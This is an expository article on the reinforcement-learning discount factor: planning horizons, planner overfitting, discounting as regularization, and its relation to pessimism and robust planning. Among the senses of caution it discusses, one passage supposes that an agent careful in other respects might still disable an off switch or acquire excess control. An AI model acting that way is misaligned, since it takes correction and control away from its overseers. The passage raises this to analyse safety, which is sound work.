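# The discount factor and cautious behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

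## What a discount factor is and what caution can mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Because an action also changes the situation the agent faces next, the agent can't just choose the largest immediate reward. It needs a rule for weighing reward now against reward later. The rule is to multiply a reward's weight by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma), for each step of delay.

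Most people interpret the discount factor, γ, as a measure of impatience. Designers also lower it because that can make learning from scarce data more reliable, and some AI safety researchers hope that a short-sighted agent will seek less power and game its rewards less. Both groups tend to describe the short-sighted agent as more cautious. Whether that is right depends on which meanings of "short-sighted" and "cautious" they use, since each word has several.

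### Decision processes, values and the Bellman equation

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, rewards, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low, and it can search, wait or go home to recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects, and a reward of −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

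A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discounted sum of that stream is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

value of a state = expected (immediate reward + γ × value of the next state)

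An exercise in the same chapter shows how much can hang on γ. From a starting state the agent may go left or right, and either way it comes back after two steps and chooses again, forever. Going left pays 1 at once and 0 on the way back. Going right pays 0 at once and 2 on the way back. Write L for the value of the starting state if the agent always goes left, and R if it always goes right. Applying the Bellman equation twice gives

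L = 1 + γ(0 + γL), so L = 1/(1 − γ²)

R = 0 + γ(2 + γR), so R = 2γ/(1 − γ²)

Going right is better exactly when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the values are about 5.26 for left and 9.47 for right. At γ = 0, which Sutton and Barto call "myopic", the values are 1 and 0, and the agent always goes left.

Many learning algorithms turn the Bellman equation into an update. They replace the stored estimate for a state with the reward just received plus γ times the stored estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping. Its weakness is that an error in one estimate passes into any estimate computed from it.

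### How far ahead the agent looks

The usual summary of γ is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that carry real weight.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Steps that hold 99% of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 459 |

Rewards and penalties beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps hold about 65% of the weight, and the rest is spread over later steps in decreasing amounts. A large enough reward or penalty beyond the horizon can still determine which action the agent chooses.

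No single discount factor is neutral, because the best one depends on the task. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple agents to collect 40 rewards on a grid, with effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were tightly clustered and about 32 when they were further apart. In another task, where a large reward disappeared after a time limit, 128 steps worked best.

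### Three readings of the same number

In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish the meanings of γ by where the number comes from.

The discount factor may come from a preference for earlier reward. A reward t steps away is then worth γ^t times as much as the same reward today, which is equivalent to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, or about 11% at γ = 0.9. Koopmans first axiomatized this model of preference in 1960. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that it describes people well, arguing that reinforcement learning researchers adopted a constant rate for practical reasons and that nobody has established that it fits human preferences in general. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue reviewed the behavioural evidence and found little support for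 the model.

The number may also describe a chance of stopping. Suppose that at every step something outside the agent's influence, such as an engine failure, ends the process with probability 1 − γ. The agent does no discounting and just adds up whatever it receives. A reward at delay t arrives only if the process has survived t steps, so

expected total = Σ Pr(still running after t steps) × E[r_t]

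= Σ γ^t × E[r_t]

which is the discounted value. The expected lifetime of such a process is 1/(1 − γ), so on this reading the effective horizon is a literal quantity. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) accordingly classes the discounted problem as a finite one that people often mistake for an infinite one.

If γ is read as the chance of continuing at each step, it should usually be very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which implies a γ of about 0.999998. An engineer who plans for that plant with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 hours, and must have some other reason for the choice. This reading also requires that the agent's actions not affect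 the chance of stopping. If they do, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out, a constant γ may misdescribe that chance.

When a task has no built-in time preference and no such hazard, γ is a setting of the algorithm. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting. It keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. It also makes computation converge, because each full round of Bellman updates shrinks the largest error in the values to at most γ times its previous size. Cutting an error a hundredfold takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and at most 459 at γ = 0.99. Discounting also reduces the variance of estimates by giving less weight to noisy future rewards, but it adds some bias.

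### The discount factor of the task and that of the planner

If the discount factor represents a preference or a hazard, it is part of the task, and changing it changes the problem the agent has to solve. The designer is free to tune it if it is only a setting of the algorithm. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate these two roles in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation discount factor is used to judge the final policy. The algorithm finds that policy using a planning discount factor, which they call the guidance discount factor and which may be lower.

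When an agent plans with a discount factor that differs from the one used to evaluate it, the resulting loss is called planning loss. It is the largest gap in value at any state between the best policy and the one the algorithm found, measured in the true environment with the evaluation discount factor. In the left-or-right exercise, suppose the evaluation discount factor is 0.9 and the agent plans with 0.4. It goes left and collects a value of 5.26 when 9.47 was available, a planning loss of about 4.2. If the agent has a perfect model of the environment, the only possible benefit of planning with the lower discount factor is less computation.

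Planning with a lower γ can help because the agent's model is imperfect. An agent that estimates its environment from limited data can overfit, mistaking chance patterns in the data for real features of the environment, and a shorter planning horizon can limit the effect of these errors. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term "discount regularization" for running the learning algorithm with a lower discount factor than the task specifies. Most claims that a lower discount factor makes an agent safer or more reliable are about lowering the discount factor used for planning while leaving the one used for evaluation unchanged.

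### Three things that go by the name of a shorter horizon

Lowering γ is only one way to shorten a horizon, and researchers use the same phrase for two other changes.

One method leaves γ unchanged and reduces the number of bootstrapped updates between a reward and the decision it informs. With one-step updates, information about a reward at the end of a 512-state chain has to pass through about 512 successive estimates to reach the start. An algorithm that adds up 64 actual rewards before using a stored estimate needs about 8. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) compared these two schemes with γ fixed at 1. The correct values are the same under both, so the agent's task is unchanged, but under the second an error can pass from one estimate to another fewer times. Its drawback is that when the data come from someone else's behaviour, the 64 rewards reflect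 that behaviour, and, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes, it becomes unclear which policy the learned values describe.

The other change cuts the experience itself, by shortening episodes or limiting the window within which later rewards can count towards an action. A window can remove a distant penalty altogether, whereas discounting only shrinks it. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) constructs a case in which cutting the experience does harm. At every step a greedy action earns a reward of 1 and a patient action earns 0, and a learner that has been greedy even once receives a penalty at the end. Suppose there are ten such steps and the penalty is 20. A learner that sees only the ten steps always chooses the greedy action, however large the penalty is. A learner that sees the whole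 episode but discounts at γ = 0.9 values ten greedy steps at about 6.5 and the delayed penalty at about 7.0, so it stays patient. At γ = 0.8 the figures are about 4.5 and 2.1, so it chooses the greedy action.

Language models illustrate why these settings should be kept separate. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) that developers commonly set γ to 1 when they train such models by reinforcement learning, because every response has a finite length. Lee and Ryu note in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) that most of the rigorous theory behind the training methods assumes γ below 1 and so does not cover this practice. An agent with γ = 1 can still have a short horizon if its episodes are short.

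How much γ matters in such training depends on how episodes end. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that if every episode lasts the same number of steps and the only reward comes at the end, γ does not change the ranking of policies, because it scales every outcome by the same factor. If an episode can finish early, a γ below 1 favours quick success over slower but more probable success. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a "length tax" on agents that work over many turns. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 improved its task-completion score by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters respectively.

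Penalising delay is sometimes useful. In *GEM* (2025), a small model had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50 from hints of "higher" and "lower", and a smaller γ pushed it towards binary search, the quickest method. Other researchers, whose training method does not accommodate a γ below 1, get the same efficiency by tuning the maximum number of turns. Agents trained in these two ways may behave alike, even though only the first method changes the discount.

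### Four senses of caution

The weakest sense of caution is having low value estimates. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9, so an agent with the lower discount factor has lower estimates. Lower estimates don't necessarily change the agent's behaviour, because subtracting the same amount from the estimate for every action leaves the best action unchanged.

In a second sense, a cautious agent avoids actions about which it has little data. This kind of caution, called pessimism, matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions to test its estimates. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes an algorithm that subtracts from each estimated value a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about that action in that state. Suppose one action has an estimated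 value of 5 from 400 observations, another has 6 from 4 observations, and the penalty is 4 divided by the square root of the number of observations. The adjusted values are 4.8 and 4, so the agent takes the first action. It may miss a better outcome, since, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the true value of the action with less data could be high.

Caution can also mean avoiding harm that is delayed or irreversible. Even with perfect evidence about the harm, an agent's choice depends on how much weight it gives that harm. In a small example that Samiei and colleagues call a hazard fork, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². The agent goes right, and takes the later loss, only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A far-sighted agent goes left because it gives the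 loss nearly full weight, and a very short-sighted one goes left because it heavily discounts even the 50.

In the remaining sense, the one safety researchers usually mean, a cautious agent does not acquire more control over its surroundings than the job needs, and it does not resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. This is separate from the other three senses. An agent that was careful in all of those might still disable an off switch, because doing so could be a thoroughly documented action that would not reduce its reward later.

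Changing γ can make an agent more cautious in one of these senses and less cautious in another. When γ drops from 0.9 to 0.5 in the hazard fork, the agent switches from the safe branch to the harmful one. Its estimate for the harmful branch rises from 4.5 to 12.5 because the loss comes after the gain and shrinks faster. The same change might also leave the agent with less to gain from building up control over many steps, which a designer who cared mainly about control could count as an improvement.

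## A lower discount factor as a guard against overfitting

### How a planner overfits its model

Suppose an agent has tried each action in each state only a few times. The simplest way to use the data is certainty equivalence, which treats the observed frequencies as the true transition probabilities and computes the best policy under them. This method picks the policy with the highest estimated value from a very large set, and a policy can have the highest estimate because it is good or because errors in the model happen to favour it.

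Suppose a risky action leads with probability 0.1 to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. A safe action gives a reward of 20 at once and nothing afterwards. With an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, the risky action is worth 0.1 × 0.99/0.01 = 9.9, so the safe one is better. Suppose the agent has tried the risky action twice and reached the rewarding state once, which happens 18% of the time. It then estimates the probability as 0.5. If it plans with γ = 0.99, it values the risky action at 49.5 and takes it. If it plans with γ = 0.9, it values the risky action at 4.5 and correctly takes the safe one. The lower discount factor helps here only because the estimate is too high. If the true probability were 0.5, the safe action would be the wrong choice.

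According to Jiang and colleagues, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) were the first to show that a short horizon can reduce losses of this general kind, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*. They used Tetris, where a line removed late counts as much as one removed early, so the natural discount factor is 1. Their algorithm was given the rules, but Tetris has so many board positions that it could only approximate their values. It removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and a little over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88.

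Petrik and Scherrer first tried to explain this with the standard bounds on approximation error, which shrink quickly as γ falls. They then showed that those bounds can overstate the true error a thousandfold at γ = 0.999, so they settled on another explanation, that rewards in Tetris are sparse. A line has ten squares and a piece has four, so a reward arrives about every 2.5 moves, while approximation error enters at every move. Lowering γ therefore removes more error than useful information about reward.

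### Counting the policies that can be optimal

Jiang and colleagues treated the errors that come from having few samples as a case of overfitting. In ordinary machine learning, a learner that can choose among many hypotheses needs more data than one that can choose among few. They claim that γ controls how many policies the planner is effectively choosing among.

To make this exact, they fix the states, the actions and the rewards, and let the transition probabilities be anything at all. They then count the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. Their theorem has three parts:

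- At γ = 0 the count is 1, provided no state has two equally rewarding best actions. The only candidate is the policy that takes the largest immediate reward everywhere.
- As γ rises, policies join the set and none leaves it.
- For γ close enough to 1, the count is at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided some state offers less than the highest reward.

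With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies, and the theorem guarantees that at least 256 of them can be optimal.

The proof of the middle part uses self-loops. Take a policy that is optimal in some environment at γ = 0.5, and suppose the planner now uses 0.9. Slow the environment down, so that at each step the agent stays where it is with probability α and otherwise moves as before. The Bellman equation for the slowed environment is

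V = reward + 0.9 × (αV + (1 − α) × value of the next state)

Collecting the terms in V gives

V = reward/(1 − 0.9α) + [0.9(1 − α)/(1 − 0.9α)] × value of the next state

With α = 8/9, the bracket equals 0.5 and the reward is multiplied by 5. The far-sighted agent in the slow environment then faces the same problem as the short-sighted agent in the original one, except that every value is five times as large. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the old policy is still optimal. The same construction works for any increase in the discount factor from γ to γ′, with α = (1 − γ/γ′)/(1 − γ).

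For the last part, Jiang and colleagues pick one state that offers the highest reward and a second whose best reward is lower, and make both inescapable. In every other state, the action an arbitrary policy chooses leads to the first state, and any other action leads to the second. The advantage of reaching the first state is γ/(1 − γ) times the difference in reward per step. This advantage grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it eventually outweighs any immediate reward, and the arbitrary policy becomes optimal.

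Those environments are contrived, and the theorem doesn't establish how fast the count grows in between. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this growth by drawing random transition probabilities for a problem with 10 states and 2 actions until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count grew gradually, and their fitted curve, 11e^γ − 10, gives about 8 policies at γ = 0.5 and about 20 at 0.99, far below the 256 reached in the theorem's environments.

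### The bound on planning loss

The count enters a bound on planning loss. Suppose the planner knows the rewards and has n samples of each action in each state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R_max × (γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] × √(ln(2|S||A|·|Π|/δ)/(2n))

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, γ_eval is the evaluation discount factor, γ is the planning discount factor, and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ.

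The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons and vanishes when γ = γ_eval. The second term is the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks as data accumulate and grows with γ, because there are more candidate policies and because errors build up over a longer horizon.

With an evaluation discount factor of 0.99 and a planning discount factor of 0.9, the horizon cost is (100 − 10) × R_max, or 90 times the maximum reward. No policy can be worth more than 100 times the maximum reward, so the bound barely narrows the range of possible losses, even with unlimited data.

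The horizon at which the bound is lowest is still informative. With R_max = 1, the bound is 100 − H + 2cH², where H is the planner's effective horizon and c is the square root. For fixed c, the bound is smallest at H = 1/(4c), where it equals 100 − H/2. The table below gives the results for 10 states, 2 actions and 95% certainty, with the policy count set to its maximum of 1,024.

| Samples of each action in each state | Best effective horizon | Best γ | Bound on the loss |
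|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 0.90 | 95.2 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.97 | 84.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 | 0.99 | 52.1 |

The best horizon grows with the square root of the amount of data. Jiang and colleagues wanted to explain this growth, but the last column shows that the bound explains little about the horizon's size.

The arithmetic also suggests that the policy count matters less than its place in the theory would imply, because it sits inside a logarithm inside a square root. Replacing 1,024 policies with one lowers the error term by only 30%, whereas moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100 through the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Arumugam and colleagues likewise found that their estimate of the count had fairly little effect on the shape of the bound. In a problem with 1,000 states, the count could matter more, changing the error term by a factor of up to about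 8. In small problems, though, most of the effect comes from errors accumulating over the horizon.

### What happened in random environments

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to 5 of the states, and average rewards were between 0 and 1. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of 10 random actions, which gave an average of 2.5 to 25 samples for each state-action pair. They planned in the estimated model with values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and evaluated every resulting policy in the true environment using γ = 0.99.

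Planning loss was U-shaped in γ, with its lowest point well below 0.99. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost all of the individual MDPs, but the average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65 across all dataset sizes. Choosing γ by the bound would have given γ = 0 for datasets this small, so the bound is too pessimistic about longer horizons as well as about the loss. In the MDP whose curves were plotted, the average loss was at most about 5.

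A related test shows more directly that overfitting is the cause. The planner received the true rewards and between 2 and 20 samples of each action in each state, and its policies were scored in both the estimated model and the real environment. As γ rose, the score in the estimated model kept improving, while the score in the real environment improved and then got worse. Machine learning researchers see the same pattern when a model is too flexible for the amount of data it is trained on.

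The effect also appears when the rules are known exactly but the planner has too little computing time to use them. Jiang and colleagues used a search algorithm that simulates possible futures from the current position to play a game where a robot collects rock samples on a 7 × 8 map. An intermediate search depth scored best, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated futures from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

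A lower discount factor can also help when an agent learns from demonstrations instead of samples. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that infer a reward function from an expert's choices and then plan with it. In four kinds of grid task, the expert used γ = 0.99, but the learned policy agreed with the expert in the most states when the learner used a lower γ, whatever the amount of data. As the amount of data grew, the best γ first fell sharply and then rose. Xu and colleagues also extend the counting theorem to this setting, but the extension holds only if the most rewarding action in each state is fixed. If rewards can vary freely, every policy is optimal for some reward function even at γ = 0, so the number of potentially optimal policies no longer depends on γ.

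Other constraints on planning can also reduce overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the random-MDP experiment with γ left at 0.99 and a planner that assumed it would sometimes act at random. Much as with discounting, some assumed randomness helped, and the best amount fell as data increased. They suggest that random actions make the distant future less predictable and so also shorten the planning horizon. In a simulated moon landing, they instead limited the size of the policy's neural network. Larger networks kept scoring better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 units they landed worse in the simulator itself.

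A designer still has to choose γ without seeing the true environment. Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and scoring the resulting policy in a model built from the rest. No fixed γ they tried was best at every dataset size, and cross-validation came close to the best at all of them. However, a model built from a small held-out sample looks less random than the real environment, and a myopic policy can score too well in it.

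*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) presents an algorithm that aims for the highest long-run average reward. It tries a range of discount factors, computes for each one a level of average reward that the resulting policy will reach with high probability, and keeps the policy with the highest guaranteed level. The effective horizons it tries lie between √n and n, where n is the number of samples of each action in each state. With 10,000 samples, they run from 128 to 8,192 steps, whereas the older bound put the best horizon at about 10. Much of the short-sightedness implied by the older bound therefore seems to come from the bound being loose. The guarantee requires a simulator that can supply the same number of samples of every action in every state, which an agent learning from its own experience rarely has.

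### The penalty hidden in a lower discount factor

Many agents never build a model. Temporal-difference methods, for example, apply the bootstrapped update directly to stored values. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, by Amit, Meir and Ciosek, showed that lowering γ in these methods is the same as keeping the original γ and adding a penalty on large value estimates.

The derivation takes two lines. Let V(s) be the stored value of the current state, V(s′) that of the next state, r the reward and a the learning rate. The change to V(s) under the lower γ is

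a × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Taking out a factor of γ/γ_eval and splitting the last term gives

(aγ/γ_eval) × [(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V(s)]

Apart from the final term, this is the ordinary update at the evaluation discount factor, with larger rewards and a smaller learning rate. The final term pulls the estimate towards zero in proportion to its size, as a penalty of λV(s)² would with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ). Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore the same as multiplying rewards by 1.1, cutting the learning rate by about 9% and adding a penalty with λ = 0.05. Lowering it to 0.5 raises λ to 0.49.

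L2 regularization, a standard method in machine learning, penalizes the squares of a model's parameters. The penalty from discounting has the same form if the agent stores one value per state and the data cover all states equally. If coverage is uneven, the two differ, because the discounting penalty applies only when the agent updates a state. States that appear rarely in the data are penalized little, and states that never appear are not penalized at all, even though the agent may need the most protection where it has the least data.

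Amit and colleagues tested this on randomly generated 4 × 4 grids, with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 environments per setting. When data were scarce, a lower γ substantially reduced the error in the value estimates, and L2 regularization did about as well. With 400 samples, lowering γ helped more when the data were spread evenly over the states, as expected from the analysis. But L2 regularization also helped more with even data, although its penalty does not depend on how often the agent visits a state. The hidden penalty therefore can't fully explain why a low γ is less useful when data are uneven.

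They also varied the mixing rate, which is how quickly the process's state stops depending on where it started. Both kinds of regularization helped more when mixing was slow. A slow-mixing process stays in one region for a long time, so a short record of it represents the environment poorly and the estimates vary more between datasets. Using both together could work considerably better than either alone. On simulated robot-control tasks, the results varied much more between tasks.

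### How the structure of the task sets the horizon

Two problems with the same amount of data can need different planning horizons. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for properties of the environment that limit the harm of a short horizon when the model is accurate. The two most relevant here are value-function variation and action variation. Value-function variation, written κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states under the best policy. Action variation, written δ_A here, measures how much the choice of action changes where the agent goes next. It ranges from 0, when the choice has no effect, to 2, when two actions can lead to entirely different states.

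Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended these results to inaccurate models. They compare the planner's γ with the Blackwell discount factor, γ_B, the level above which the optimal policy stops changing. For an accurate model, the earlier bound on the loss from using a smaller γ is

κ(γ_B − γ)/(1 − γ_B) × (δ_A/2)/(1 − γ_B(1 − δ_A/2))

With γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and δ_A = 2, the bound is 9κ. In the worst case, κ is 10 times the maximum reward and the bound is again 90. If the best and worst states differ by one unit of reward, the bound falls to 9. If actions have no effect on what comes next, the bound is 0 and the agent loses nothing by planning with γ = 0. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions do not affect how later ones turn out.

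They also argue that a shorter horizon suits agents that see their surroundings poorly. They generated 10,000 MDPs with 10 states and merged the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell, and it was 0 with a single observation. They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With clean sensors, the highest discount factor, 0.98, worked best. With moderate sensor noise, some lower values did better, and with heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

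*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" for a different structural measure, which combines how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively with how many random continuations it must then sample to find good actions. A game can last for thousands of steps and still have a short horizon in this sense if random play after the first few moves shows which of them were good. In the paper's benchmark environments, this measure was better than several earlier bounds at predicting how much experience two standard learning algorithms needed.

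### Simpler policies and safer policies

Regularization makes an agent's choices less sensitive to accidents in its data, but it does not necessarily make the resulting policy safe. At γ = 0, the only candidate policy is the simplest one, which maximizes immediate reward. It cannot overfit the estimated transitions because it does not use them, but this means it also does not use good evidence that an action leads to disaster. Planning loss does not measure safety either, because it counts only the reward the designer specified. If that reward leaves out some harm, an agent that overfits less may become better at earning reward while doing that harm.

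A lower discount factor can also make an agent fail at a task even when its model of the task is exact. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) examines robots that must reach a goal at the lowest total cost, and warns that discounting can make an endless loop appear to have a lower cost than reaching the goal. Suppose driving in a circle uses 1 unit of energy per step, while climbing a ramp to the goal uses 20 units once and ends the task. At γ = 0.9 the discounted cost of circling forever is only 10, so the planner circles, although the energy it uses grows without limit. It takes the ramp only if γ is above 0.95. The paper acknowledges that a careful choice of discount factor would avoid the loop, but more data would not help, because the robot's model is already exact.

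## Whether a lower discount factor amounts to pessimism

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a lower discount factor γ not only reduces overfitting but also makes an agent pessimistic, because the agent is then planning for the worst of a set of possible environments. If so, a designer with only a fixed dataset could make an agent wary of poorly understood actions just by lowering γ. However, a theorem published a year later implies that planning for the best of those environments leads to exactly the same behaviour.

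### How pessimistic value iteration works

An agent that can still experiment often does well to be optimistic. It raises its estimates for actions it knows little about, tries them, and learns whether they deserved it. An agent with a fixed dataset never learns this, so, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains, optimism leads it to choose poorly supported actions with confidence. Jin, Yang and Wang's algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, does the opposite. It repeats three steps until the values settle:

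1. Estimate the value of each action in each state from the data, as the average reward plus γ times the average value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty that reflects the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. Set the value of each state to the highest penalized value among its actions.

The penalties must be large enough that, with high probability, each is at least as large as the error in the estimate it applies to. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, Hu and colleagues' penalty reduces to β/√(n + 1), where β is a constant and n is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state.

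A single decision shows why this works. The true value of the chosen action is at least its penalized estimate, which is at least the penalized estimate of the best action. The best action's penalized estimate is below its true value by at most twice its penalty. The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however uncertain it is about the others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents this as the main advantage of pessimism, because the data need to cover only one good policy well, whereas a learner without pessimism needs data that cover all policies.

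In the overfitting example, the agent chose between a safe action worth 20 and a risky one that it valued at 49.5 with γ = 0.99, because half of its tries had succeeded. Suppose the agent knows everything about the problem except the risky action's chance of success. A standard penalty that covers the error with 95% probability is 99 × √(1.84/n), where n is the number of tries. After 2 tries, the penalty is about 95, so the agent takes the safe action. After 2,000 tries, the penalty is about 3, which lowers the risky action's value to 46.5, so the agent takes the risky action. If half of the tries still succeed, the agent switches to the risky action after about 21 tries.

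An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 and no penalty values the risky action at 4.5 after 2 tries and after 2,000. Its caution is justified at first but does not decrease as it gathers more evidence.

### A lower discount factor as a worst case

Hu and colleagues call this agent pessimistic because of a result about sets of models. In each model, the agent's next state comes from the estimated model with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution with probability ε. The set containing a model for every choice of that distribution is called a contamination set. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites uses of such sets going back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1965. Robust Markov decision processes are problems in which the agent wants the policy with the best worst-case value over a set of models. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision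 Processes* (2026), cover these problems.

Hu and colleagues prove in a lemma that the best worst-case value an agent can reach over this set with discount factor γ equals, up to a constant, the optimal value in the estimated model with the lower discount factor (1 − ε)γ.

To derive it, note that the worst distribution always sends the agent to the state with the lowest value. Writing W for the best worst-case value, the Bellman equation is

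W(s) = max over actions of [reward + γ(1 − ε) × expected W(s′) + γε × W_min]

Now let V be the ordinary optimal value at the lower discount factor:

V(s) = max over actions of [reward + γ(1 − ε) × expected V(s′)]

Suppose that W is V plus some constant Δ. Putting V + Δ into the right-hand side of the first equation gives

V(s) + γ(1 − ε)Δ + γε(V_min + Δ) = V(s) + γΔ + γε × V_min

For this to equal V(s) + Δ, the constant must be

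Δ = γε × V_min/(1 − γ)

The first equation has only one solution, so this must be that solution. The two values differ by the same constant for every action in every state, so the same policy is optimal in both problems.

The ε that corresponds to a given planning discount factor is the reduction in γ divided by the original γ. With an evaluation discount factor of 0.99 and a planning discount factor of 0.9, ε is 0.09/0.99, or 1/11. The agent acts as if it used γ = 0.99 but expected to land in the worst state about once every 11 steps.

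*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) supports this reading. It assumes that the environment has a fail state with value 0 and that no state has a lower value. The constant then disappears, and the worst-case value equals the discounted value. The paper concludes that a smaller discount factor makes a policy more robust to changes in the environment, but it tests the policy with the original discount factor.

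*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves the same equivalence between policies and presents it as a sign of the "limited applicability" of contamination sets. Robust planning with such a set produces a policy that ordinary planning with a lower γ would also have found.

### Jumps to the worst state and to the best

Random jumps can have the same effect on the optimal policy as a lower discount factor, even if they don't lead to the worst state. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) considers jumps that occur with probability ε and lead to any distribution over states, provided it is the same for every state and action. It proves that an agent planning with discount factor γ in the model with jumps has the same optimal policy as an agent planning with (1 − ε)γ in the model without them.

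The proof begins with the fact that adding a constant c to every reward does not change the optimal policy. The agent receives an extra c at every step whatever it does, so the value of every policy rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant c = 1 to every reward when γ = 0.9 raises every value by 10 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking. Adding a constant can change the ranking, however, if the process can end or the discount factor varies.

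Next, write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s′) for the value of the best action in the next state. In the model with jumps,

Q(s, a) = reward + γ(1 − ε) × expected V(s′) without a jump + γε × expected V(s′) after a jump

The distribution after a jump does not depend on s or a, so the last term is the same constant, c, for every state and action. The equation now describes an agent that discounts at γ(1 − ε) and receives an extra c at every step. Removing c does not change the optimal policy and leaves ordinary planning with the lower discount factor.

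The theorem allows any distribution, including a jump to the worst state or to the best one. It follows that an agent that expects to land in the best state once every 11 steps chooses the same actions as one that expects to land in the worst state equally often. The same reasoning applies to an agent that optimizes its best case over the whole contamination set.

For example, with the risky and safe actions, the estimated chance of success is again one half. The worst state is the one that gives no reward, and the best is the starting state, where the agent can collect the reward of 20 again.

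| How the agent plans | Value of safe action | Value of risky action |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, no jumps | 20 | 49.5 |
| γ = 0.9, no jumps | 20 | 4.5 |
| γ = 0.99, jumps to the worst state | 20 | 4.5 |
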